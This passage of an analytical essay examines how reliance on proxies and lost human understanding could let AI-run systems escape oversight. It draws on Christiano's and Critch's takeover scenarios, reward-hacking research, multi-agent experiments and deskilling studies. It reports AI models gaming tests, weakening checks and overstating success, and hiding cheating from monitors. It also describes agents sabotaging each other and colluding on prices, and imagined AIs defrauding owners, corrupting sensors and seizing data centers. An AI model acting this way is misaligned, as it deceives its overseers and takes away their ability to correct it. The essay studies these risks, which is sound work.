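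- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.
- Any large enough push in any direction is either impossible or makes the person worse off, which is typically the case when each feature brings diminishing returns.
- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough to do serious harm.
- Nobody ever changes the goal.

The first condition often fails in practice. If miserable users leave the site, a system that maximizes revenue will protect their well-being to some extent. The second condition is also doubtful for companies with rivals, regulators and limited budgets. The theorem is best read as a warning about cases where optimization is strong and neglecting what the goal leaves out does not lower the measured result.

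Its connection to comprehension is less obvious. The person in the model treats the robot as a black box, but this ignorance does not cause the loss, which occurs whatever algorithm the robot uses. The designers cannot judge the results because they have no measure of well-being or diversity, just as the city that published its patrol formula cannot judge its results without a crime survey.

### While people can still repair the proxies

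Christiano writes that, for a while, people recognize the problems with measurable goals, improve the proxies and add restrictions against manipulation and abuse.

In the second half of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, the person reviews the world at regular intervals and each time issues a new goal, made up of the J features that currently matter most per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement until those features no longer matter more than the rest, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too fast for the person's reviews, and that the person can still change the goal. If the robot might be wasteful, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing.

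Here, comprehension causes control. The person has to see how features that no score tracks have changed, and know which of them matters most now. Without that ability, the reviews continue but the guarantee no longer holds. The condition on speed is similar to Wiener's warning that understanding can come too late to be useful.

Grue_Slinky's first objection to Christiano is that people have always managed this kind of repair. George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented an efficient method for linear optimization in the 1940s, used it to plan his diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer's solution listed. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. On this view, people apply a new tool everywhere, soon find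 out where it fails, and stop using it there, mostly without great harm.

Dantzig had two advantages, however. The computer only gave advice, as a commenter on the critique pointed out, so he could read the menu before anyone cooked it. The mistake was also obviously absurd, so he could judge the results at a glance without understanding the algorithm.

Christiano's examples mostly lack the second advantage. Corporations that pursue profit eventually make it by manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing. Investors try to use their wealth to affect the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they have done so. Police forces that aim to raise people's reported sense of security hide their failures and suppress complaints. Legislation designed to look helpful ends up undermining people's ability to perceive problems. In the last three cases, pursuing the proxy impairs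 the judgment of the people who are supposed to notice that something is wrong, which is one reason nobody corrects it.

Another reply to the critique was that Part I describes a world in which AI runs a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent, so the past offers no real precedent. Clarke reads Christiano the same way. This defense is fair, but it means that decades of successful repair count for little against the prediction, and that the decisive test may come only when it is too late to act on the result.

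### Reward hacking in frontier models

The critic's second objection was that companies had deployed a good deal of machine learning by the end of 2019, so the effects described in Part I should have begun to show, but no evidence of them had appeared. Respondents gave two examples, both open to dispute: biased classifiers, whose fairness nobody could measure, and social media algorithms that showed people extreme content to get clicks.

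The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much stronger. It concerns reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a measure without doing the task the measure stands for. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a 2025 METR experiment in which a model cheated in 80 percent of its attempts. The rate was still 80 percent when "Please do not cheat" was added to the instructions, and it was 95 percent when the model was asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

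In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number a robust measurement, so it could not say how capable the model was even though it had detected the cheating.

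Gui gave a range of models 20 hard tasks from large open-source software projects, after removing the known ways for the answers to leak. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled and mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui considers this a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers did leak. A comparison of two related models also points to training. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in a benchmark in 0.6 percent of cases, and a version trained with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9 percent.

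Most of this evidence comes from tests, but some comes from ordinary use. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce studied real coding sessions and found agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2 percent of the transcripts contained severe cases.

Reward hacking is evidence that the problem Christiano describes in Part I has begun to appear, but it doesn't establish the rest of his account. It involves one program gaming one test, often clumsily enough for an evaluator to spot, whereas Christiano describes institutions that drift for years. It is also unclear whether reward hacking increases with capability. Rogero found that studies disagree, with one benchmark showing less of it in more capable models.

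Developers have also made progress in correcting misbehavior. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first results from a public tracker that the testing firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, against 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a cheating rate of 8.0 percent for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

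*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls reward hacking a structural consequence of having capable models optimize proxies. The tendency may be structural, but rates ranging from 0.8 to 62.8 percent suggest that developers' choices greatly affect how often models act on it.

### When repair becomes trial and error

The turning point in Part I comes when the system grows too complex for people to repair by reasoning about it. They then have to repair it by trial and error, which requires another measurable goal. People still adjust the proxies, but they choose adjustments that improve some higher-level number, which is itself a proxy.

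In Christiano's account, lost comprehension contributes most to lost control when people no longer know what they wanted from a measure. Until then they can correct a bad measure, but afterward they can only check whether the correction scored well.

AI developers already face a small version of this problem. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that the obvious fix for reward hacking, penalizing it when an automatic monitor detects it during training, can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Developers want to prevent all cheating, but this training penalizes only the cheating that the monitor detects.

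Instructions have a similar weakness. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested four smaller models and found that forbidding reward hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. It also found that the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing.

A low cheating rate may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognize tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that this Anthropic model cheated in almost none of the environments in a new benchmark. In one where it did cheat, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the rate from 34 percent to 7 percent. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. METR had made a related point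 about Sol, whose faults were easy to see. It wrote that if future models show far fewer faults, it could become *more* worried, because they may have learned to evade detection.

None of this proves that people must rely on scores alone to make repairs. Hu and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on penalties. When a monitor detects a hack, they confine what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented hacks the monitor could not detect. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors, but they devised it by working out why penalties fail, the kind of understanding Christiano expects to run out.

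*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests another approach, penalizing bad methods as well as wrong answers, because a reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the model derived it or found it by guessing and checking. Because there are millions of training attempts, another AI model usually judges the methods. Rogero expects checking to become the bottleneck in AI coding as agents outgrow the tools that verify their work.

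### Opposition to reform

In the last step of Part I, large-scale attempts to fix the problem meet resistance from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". These optimizers don't need a common plan. For example, a reform that stopped police forces from hiding crime would make the crime figures worse, so every system that pursues good crime figures would work against it, much as an industry lobbies against a rule that would cut its profits.

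Ignorance plays a smaller part here, because states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily however well they understand the system. Christiano calls the system "incomprehensible" in this passage, but he is describing the resulting world, not explaining why nobody can change it. Ignorance matters more in his prediction that popular reform movements will be badly directed, because people sense that something is wrong without knowing what to demand. Educated opinion is also split, since people really are getting richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

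Christiano did not say much about why people could not recover later. Clarke tried to fill the gap with five mechanisms that could lock the outcome in:

- *Short-term incentives.* A company or government that refuses to use AI in pursuit of a bad proxy loses out to those that do use it.
- *Regulatory capture.* People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions.
- *Genuine ambiguity.* The measurable evidence all looks good, so those who say that things are going badly have only a vague feeling to appeal to.
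- *Dependency and deskilling.* Society cannot run without the systems, and the schools that once trained human replacements have closed.
- *Opposition.* The systems mislead people about how things are going, or act against attempts to change their goals.

Ambiguity is a failure of comprehension, as is the deceptive part of the fifth mechanism. Deskilling removes comprehension and the ability to do the work at the same time. The first two mechanisms can operate even when people fully understand what is happening.

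Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land for guns and tools, and each had good reason to, since the Musket Wars devastated tribes without guns. Trade made them richer at first, but by 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future and had turned to broken agreements, confiscation and war. Clarke notes that the roughly 540 chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi knew it would bring more settlers. However, the English text gave the British more than the Māori text did. Understanding the treaty better would have helped the chiefs bargain, but no tribe could safely have given up guns on its own.

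Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with most of this in the comments and said he expected lock-in mainly because of dependency and opposition. That explanation puts less weight on people failing to notice than on their being unable to act once they do.

Shah disagreed with Clarke about how hard it would be to notice such failures. Clarke had argued that the officers who manipulated CompStat were eventually caught because people can more or less see how human institutions work, whereas machine learning systems are opaque. Shah answered that these systems are far easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing people with them one at a time should not make an institution harder to understand. He thought that replacing a whole institution with a single system probably would, but that by then it would be too late to prevent the failure.

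Another commenter, Ofer, objected that anyone can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, while nobody can get a comparable answer about why Facebook's algorithm showed a user a particular post. On this view, replacing even one editor with an algorithm means losing the ability to get an explanation. Shah expected AI systems to communicate in ordinary language and behave in roughly human ways, which would preserve much of what Ofer valued. By 2026, AI agents were writing out their reasoning in words, as Shah had predicted, and monitors read it. But the experiments on forbidden reward hacking show that agents can cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

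Clarke also argued that human organizations are legible partly because people start at the bottom and earn trust as they rise. An organization of AI systems could instead copy its chief executive into every junior post. If some stranger arrangement worked better, competition would favor it even if outsiders couldn't understand it. Shah accepted this and called his own argument for continued legibility "not a particularly strong argument".

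## Judging AI-run systems by their results

People who cannot follow how an organization works can still judge it by whether its products sell, its shareholders get paid and its neighbors stay safe. In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), people run a whole civilization this way, and for years it goes well. The story is the fullest account of comprehension failing in stages. Christiano made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, and guessed that the story falls around the 10th to 20th percentile on each, so it isn't meant as a forecast. "Outer" in the title means that the AI systems pursue what their training rewarded, which is outcomes that look good to people, rather than some unrelated goal of their own.

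### From a boom to blindness

The story opens with an economic boom. Machine learning systems run factories and shipping, invest in companies and help the military decide which drones to buy. Nobody knows whether the boom is a bubble, but people can see the solar farms going up, and events still roughly make sense to them.

Eventually the engineers who review the designs no longer know what the robots in a factory are doing, why one robot design is better than another, or how much quality the designer gave up to save money. Investment advice depends on strange forecasts of the price of electricity. So people start judging by results. They know that companies pay dividends, that customers like the products and that American cities survive in war games. In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano compared this to a breeder selecting an organism by how well it does,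 ignoring how it makes decisions. He said that the less people understand a field, the more they will train AI on the outcomes of its decisions.

The AI systems' first frauds in this scenario are crude. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city, as long as the enemy fakes the messages coming out of it. When people discover these frauds, they start penalizing advisers heavily for any fraud found later, replacing audited figures with corrected ones, and checking on the city by satellite. The systems learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious next year, as well as to improve this quarter's numbers. Engineers add auditors to check the auditors, and a hundred cameras to watch any camera that might be tampered with.

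As with reward hacking, such penalties could teach a system to hide its cover-ups better instead of stopping them. Christiano said in 2023 that he didn't know which of the two a system would learn. In lectures he gave in November 2026, summarized in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argued that models do sometimes learn to hide their cover-ups better.

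In the next part of the story, the monitoring becomes too complicated to follow. Drones become able to rob and kidnap people without anyone being able to trace them to an owner. New rules and much more surveillance make towns safe again, but no human understands how the rules work. States sign treaties that people trust because nobody is dying. Generals command an army that automated contractors built and automated buyers chose.

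For a while, AI watchdogs can still explain why a development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Eventually people cannot tell a true warning from a false one. A watchdog trained to find frightening things always finds some. Ordinary auditors report that all is well, while skeptical ones always report a problem they cannot demonstrate in terms a person would understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart find huge numbers of robots and parts whose purpose they cannot work out, so they can't tell whether the factory makes consumer goods or weapons.

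At the end of the scenario, machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centers and fill the records with good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. None of this appears in the reports, because the systems' only aim was to keep trouble out of them.

| | What people can explain | What people can judge | What people can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | Most of it, in outline | Designs and results | Anything, if they accept falling behind |
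| Judging by results | Little about the newest designs | Results only | Any one system, but not the race between countries |
| Early frauds | The frauds, afterward | Results, after a delay | Any scheme they discover |
| Opaque monitoring | Neither the systems nor the checks on them | Whether they are safe and prosperous today | The whole economy, but only if rivals stop too |
| Meaningless warnings | Almost nothing | Visible harm only | Nothing in particular, since they don't know what to stop |
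| Subverted sensors | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

People first lose the ability to explain AI-run systems, which does them very little harm at the time. Soon afterward, rivalry with China, not ignorance, weakens their power to stop the process. Ignorance becomes decisive only when warnings lose their meaning. Until then, a frightened public might have accepted the sacrifices needed to stop, perhaps by treaty, but people who have heard many false alarms have no reason to accept them when the next one comes.

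Christiano doubts that society would get this far in good order, and suggests that AI systems could well be openly stealing from people much earlier, while institutions break down. He also notes that some researchers would find this failure very implausible because they expect AI systems to acquire goals of their own. Such systems would only have to stop people from taking back the resources the systems control, and could leave the sensors alone. In either case, the trouble would come before the long period in which all the reports are good and nobody understands them.

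### Can better sensors replace thinking ahead?

The experts in the story are not surprised by the catastrophe, because they never had a way to build better sensors. They could use existing sensors to design new ones, but Christiano writes that "all of them must optimize some metric we can already measure". People could really see more only when somebody had a good new idea about where to look or recognized a true warning, and by the end this was hopelessly slow.

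The city with the patrol formula shows why the claim is plausible. Suppose the city installs cameras and trains them to predict crime, scoring them against the crimes that people report. The cameras may become excellent at spotting robberies, but if they flag a protection racket whose victims are too scared to call the police, this counts as a false alarm. Adding cameras or training them for longer wouldn't fix this. A survey of residents would help, but somebody would first have to suspect that victims are keeping quiet.

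The claim is weaker for sensors that people score in other ways. If two unconnected teams each build an instrument and the instruments disagree, something is wrong, even if nobody had imagined what. In the story, the machines get around this by corrupting everything at once. AI systems may also generalize from examples. Christiano himself supposes that there is enough data about fraud for models to learn the concept, and a model that has learned it might recognize a type of fraud that no person has thought of.

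This suggests that Christiano's claim would be wrong if systems trained only on known kinds of failure regularly discovered new kinds, and people could confirm the discoveries independently. Optimizing existing measures would then be extending what people can see. It would also count against the claim if people could check an AI's proposal for a new sensor much faster than they could have invented one, because their own foresight would no longer limit how quickly they could add sensors. People's slowness matters less if change is slow. Christiano guesses that going from a somewhat weird world to an unrecognizable one would take between 3 and 30 years. He set his story near the fast end, and says it would be significantly less scary at a much slower pace.

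There is some evidence on each side. Hu and colleagues' method against reward hacking worked even on hacks that their monitor missed. So better protection doesn't always require knowing each problem in advance, although people did devise the method.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), a detailed account of using AI to review AI, supports the other side. It describes one researcher's work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks, and names Christiano's story among the ways such behavior could end in a takeover. The researcher found that AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it, especially where the work was hard to check. A second AI acting as reviewer caught many problems, but it was much more likely to miss cheating unless someone had told it to look for cheating, and for which type. Occasionally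 a write-up fooled even a reviewer that had been told to look for the exact trick the first AI had used. Measures tailored to particular problems fixed about 80 percent of one and 50 percent of another, and tailoring them took human judgment.

This roughly fits Christiano's claim, since the reviewers did best when a person had already worked out what might go wrong. But the evidence is one person's experience with two models that newer ones have replaced. The same researcher gave a 70 percent chance that this behavior would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree.

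### The production web

Christiano had written his story some months before Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) reminded him to post it. Critch's post tells a similar story but gives a different cause. Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, imagined software that recommends business decisions and turns out to do nearly all of a manager's job. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, negotiate faster and more creatively, and they increasingly trade with each other. In time they form a "production web" that needs nothing from any company outside it. They replace their human workers and give them very generous retirement packages.

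The companies sell people a wide range of goods at very low prices. They stop using ordinary money because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even worried board members cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts cannot help, because the test in American competition law is harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. People eventually become certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

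Critch wrote four versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how that spending benefits society. These demands don't change the outcome, because countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. In the fastest version, software organizations that trade in a new digital currency transform the world economy in about a year, winning people over with free houses.

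Andrew Critch called this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it reaches the same outcome whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going.

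Comprehension matters less in Critch's stories than in Christiano's. Regulators get much more information in the version with detailed reports, but the outcome is the same. In every version people eventually understand what is happening, and this doesn't save them. Their earlier ignorance gives the companies more time, and an early enough warning might have changed the outcome, but nothing in Critch's stories suggests that countries competing for growth would have heeded it.

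### Is the fault competition or misaligned AI?

Christiano disputed this in the comments on Critch's post. He asked why a company would maximize production if its AI served the shareholders. He argued that a company with loyal AI would also automate fully, trade as fast as possible and invest heavily, but would eventually give the proceeds to its owners, who would spend them on things like food and clean water. He also asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't simply explain to the board where things were heading.

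In Critch's scenario, a company's board and its AI at first meet regularly to check that the AI is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but a board that stopped alone would put its company at a disadvantage.

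He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A tiny flaw repeated often enough could leave nothing of what people wanted, just as 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. This follows only if the flaws compound and nobody corrects them, which is part of what the two men disagreed about.

Christiano sees a clear case of misalignment in an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. He said the machines in his own story are all misaligned too, and that none of them is trying to help but held back by the system around it.

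He also thought that competition works too slowly to explain the disaster. Suppose the average investor saves 99 percent of income and someone who cares about human welfare saves only 95 percent. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fraction of the original share that remains is

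10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

so the loss is nearer a third, which helps his case. Looking after people costs very little in such a rich world.

Another participant, Carl Shulman, argued that a few great powers could force a slowdown, and that they already regulate companies for far less serious reasons than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, he argued, these powers would know what was coming, and they would be few enough to reach a deal. Critch wasn't convinced. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction this century from a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, compared with about 3 percent for a takeover by a single power.

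Rohin Shah suggested that the two stories need both failures, and that fixing either failure would make the stories much less plausible. Critch agreed. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the main disagreement, which is about how much of a disadvantage oversight is. Christiano's savings example accounts for the money spent on people, but not for the disadvantage of slowing decisions down until people can follow them, which Critch's boards are unwilling to accept. Christiano can reply that nobody needs to follow every decision of an AI that really is loyal. But the board would then have to know that the AI is loyal, and it has canceled the meetings where it might have learned this.

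### Why competition penalizes understanding

In an earlier interview, while he was at OpenAI, Christiano described the choice that such a board faces. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. Its owners can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up many things their AI could have done for them.

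Some invented numbers show how much a company might lose by insisting on understanding its plans. Suppose an AI considers a million plans whose values follow a bell curve, and the managers can understand one in a hundred of them, no better or worse on average than the rest. If the company will accept any plan, it gets the best of a million, typically 4.9 standard deviations above the average. If it accepts only plans its managers understand, it gets the best of 10,000, at about 3.9. If the managers can understand only one plan in 10,000, it gets the best of a hundred, at about 2.5. The loss grows as the AI moves further beyond the managers' understanding, even if the managers are as capable as before.

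Checking also takes time. A company whose managers take a week to understand each deal loses business to one that signs the same day, even if both would approve the same deals.

Part of the bolder company's advantage may not be real. If it chooses plans by their measured value, it will also choose some that score well without being good, as when the police chief lowered reported crime by discouraging reports. When an error comes to light quickly and hurts the company that made it, understanding is a competitive advantage. The clients in Christiano's story who lost money in the Ponzi scheme would gladly have paid for an adviser they could follow. Understanding becomes a competitive disadvantage when the harm comes late, falls on somebody else, or is never measured.

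Christiano said in the interview that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem at all, because people with secure property could otherwise opt out and take things slowly. But he added that most people would hurry even without competition, because they want nicer things next year, and that the problem might then be a third as large. He and Critch therefore agree that competition makes people hand over decisions before they are ready. They differ on whether competition would still do much harm if the AI receiving those decisions were honest.

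### What AI agents do among themselves

Neither man had any systems to test this on in 2021, but some existed by 2026. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested groups of Claude models in markets, on shared computers and in committees.

In one of them, three to eight agents sold the same product, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximizing its own profit. In textbook theory, sellers in this position undercut each other until the price falls to cost. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded by using the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Each agent did what its owner asked, but customers paid more, so the agents' loyalty did not make the outcome good for everyone. This supports Critch's general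 point, although the agents did harm by escaping competition, while the companies he describes do harm by giving in to it.

Price collusion without a private channel is also hard to detect from results. There are no incriminating messages to find, and identical prices don't prove collusion, since perfect competition would produce them too. To tell the two apart, a regulator would have to know the sellers' costs, which nobody outside the companies knows in the production web scenario.

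Two other experiments are relevant to the watchdogs whose warnings lost their meaning. In the first, an agent made decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could have worked this out because the reports overlapped. As that scout lied more, the share of correct decisions fell to about 62 percent for Sonnet models but stayed near 85 percent for the newer Mythos 5. In the second, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, and only one member knew each of the facts that settled the matter. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time and groups of other models between 17 and 36 percent, whereas a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

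Anthropic notes that making agents more skeptical would help them deal with the liar but make them more likely to ignore the lone colleague who is right. Human societies handle this problem with courts, reputations and peer review, and AI agents have nothing equivalent yet. Still, Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which is some evidence that AI monitors can learn to tell good warnings from bad. However, the researchers knew the right answer in these tests, whereas nobody knows it in Christiano's story.

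In one experiment, three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or reached no resolution, while 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Christiano could fairly point out that an agent that plants malware on a colleague's machine is itself poorly aligned, so this is not a case of well-aligned agents in a bad system. Anthropic still concludes that making models more intelligent or aligning them individually is not enough to produce coordination.

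The truces raise a different worry. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest and use the winner's language. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but would probably favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught picking a metric to suit itself. The two losing agents conceded and gave up the task their users had set them. The three instructions were incompatible, so they couldn't all be followed, and a contest is much better than sabotage. But the agents decided a question that the people who gave the instructions should have decided. Those people could at least notice that their program was in the wrong language, though owners who check only whether the program runs would miss it.

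## How reliance on proxies and loss of understanding feed each other

Owners who check only whether a program runs have little reason to learn how it works, or to pay anyone else to learn. After some years, they may be unable to find anyone who can check more than that. Grey and Segerie describe enfeeblement, one of the hazards in ARCHES, as a similar spiral in which people who lose skills to AI depend on it more. They may also lose the ability to recognize bad advice that might otherwise have made them stop relying on it.

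### The loop in a police department

The city with the AI patrol planner shows how the spiral could run:

1. Nobody at headquarters can explain the patrol plans, so the council judges them by the yearly robbery survey.
2. The survey looks good, so officers stop drawing up plans by hand and the police academy drops the course.
3. For the same reason, the council lets the system take over staff rosters and emergency dispatch, without waiting for anyone to understand the patrol plans.
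4. The system now has more parts, which affect each other, and fewer people have the training to explain any of them. The council judges more of the city's policing by results.

None of these steps is inevitable. The academy could keep the course, and the council could refuse to expand a system that nobody can explain. How far the loop goes depends on how fast the system grows, how fast people learn about it, and how fast they forget.

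### A small model

A simple model shows how these rates interact. Its numbers are invented, and it is an illustration, not a forecast. Let U be the share of a system that people can explain, g the system's growth per period and a the rate at which people learn. The share in the next period is then

U′ = U × (1 + a(1 − U)) / (1 + g)

The numerator describes learning. People learn from those who already understand, so they learn little when U is small, because there are few teachers, or when U is close to 1, because little is left to learn. The denominator describes growth, assuming nobody can explain new parts when they arrive.

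If g is smaller than a, U settles at 1 − g/a. For example, if a is 0.2 and g is 0.1, people can eventually explain half of the system. If g is equal to or larger than a, U falls toward zero. With a at 0.2 and g at 0.25, U starts at 0.80, falls to 0.67, 0.57 and 0.49 over the next three periods, and reaches 0.24 after ten.

People in this model forget nothing. Over the first three of those periods, the amount they can explain grows by about a fifth, but the system nearly doubles in size. The experts could truthfully say that they understand more than ever, even though they can explain a smaller share of the system.

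If each period is a year, recovery is slow. Suppose growth stops when people can explain only 5 percent of the system. U then takes 16 years to pass one half, because there are so few people to learn from. On its own, the loop makes the loss irreversible only if nobody who understands any of the system is left or nobody can stop the growth.

If people also lose a share f of their understanding each period through lack of practice, U settles at a lower level, 1 − (g + f)/a, and falls toward zero when growth and forgetting together outpace learning. If f is larger than a, people lose their understanding even if the system never changes. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly unused skills fade and how well people learn while AI does the work, and researchers have begun to measure both.

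### Do people lose skills they stop practicing?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

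The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

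Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions a possible mechanism. In an eye-tracking study, doctors' eyes traveled less far across the screen when AI software was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the software's marker may search less thoroughly without one, and they are less likely to notice what the software misses. They would then be losing part of their ability to judge its results.

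The study was only observational, and its two groups of patients differed in age and sex, which the analysis could not fully correct for. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

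Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that trials of such software may overstate its benefits. Doctors who use the software on some days of a trial may do worse on the days without it, which would make the software look better by comparison. This would strengthen the loop, because AI's measured benefit would grow as people's own skills declined. Zhou finds the idea hard to support without examining each trial's design more closely.

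Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when the software goes away again. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without it, then with it, then without it. The figures show how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
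|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterward than before. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen to 0.69 times their earlier level. The Norwegian confidence intervals go no lower than 0.76 for the experienced doctors and 0.79 for the others, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely. But the comparison is rough because the two teams measured different things. The less experienced doctors also had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them performed only a few colonoscopies during that phase.

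Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was real but temporary, since those doctors were still using the software on other days. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians kept their skill because they never came to depend on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it.

Other findings count against a general rule that AI erodes skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who learned with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

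In the model's terms, people may forget quickly while they use AI, but there is little evidence so far that the loss lasts, which is consistent with a loop that people can reverse. But the Polish doctors had learned their skill long before the software arrived, and people who never learned it would have to start from scratch.

### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

The evidence that AI can impair learning is stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomized trial, run for Anthropic, in which software developers learned Trio, a programming library new to all of them. The 52 mostly junior engineers completed two coding tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz on the code (InfoQ, 2026).

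Engineers who used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, reports an effect size of 0.738 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that means the average engineer without AI did better than about 77 percent of those who had it. The AI users did not finish significantly faster.

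The quiz comes close to testing comprehension as defined here, since it covered concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI users did particularly badly at finding errors. Anthropic says people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI as coding becomes more automated.

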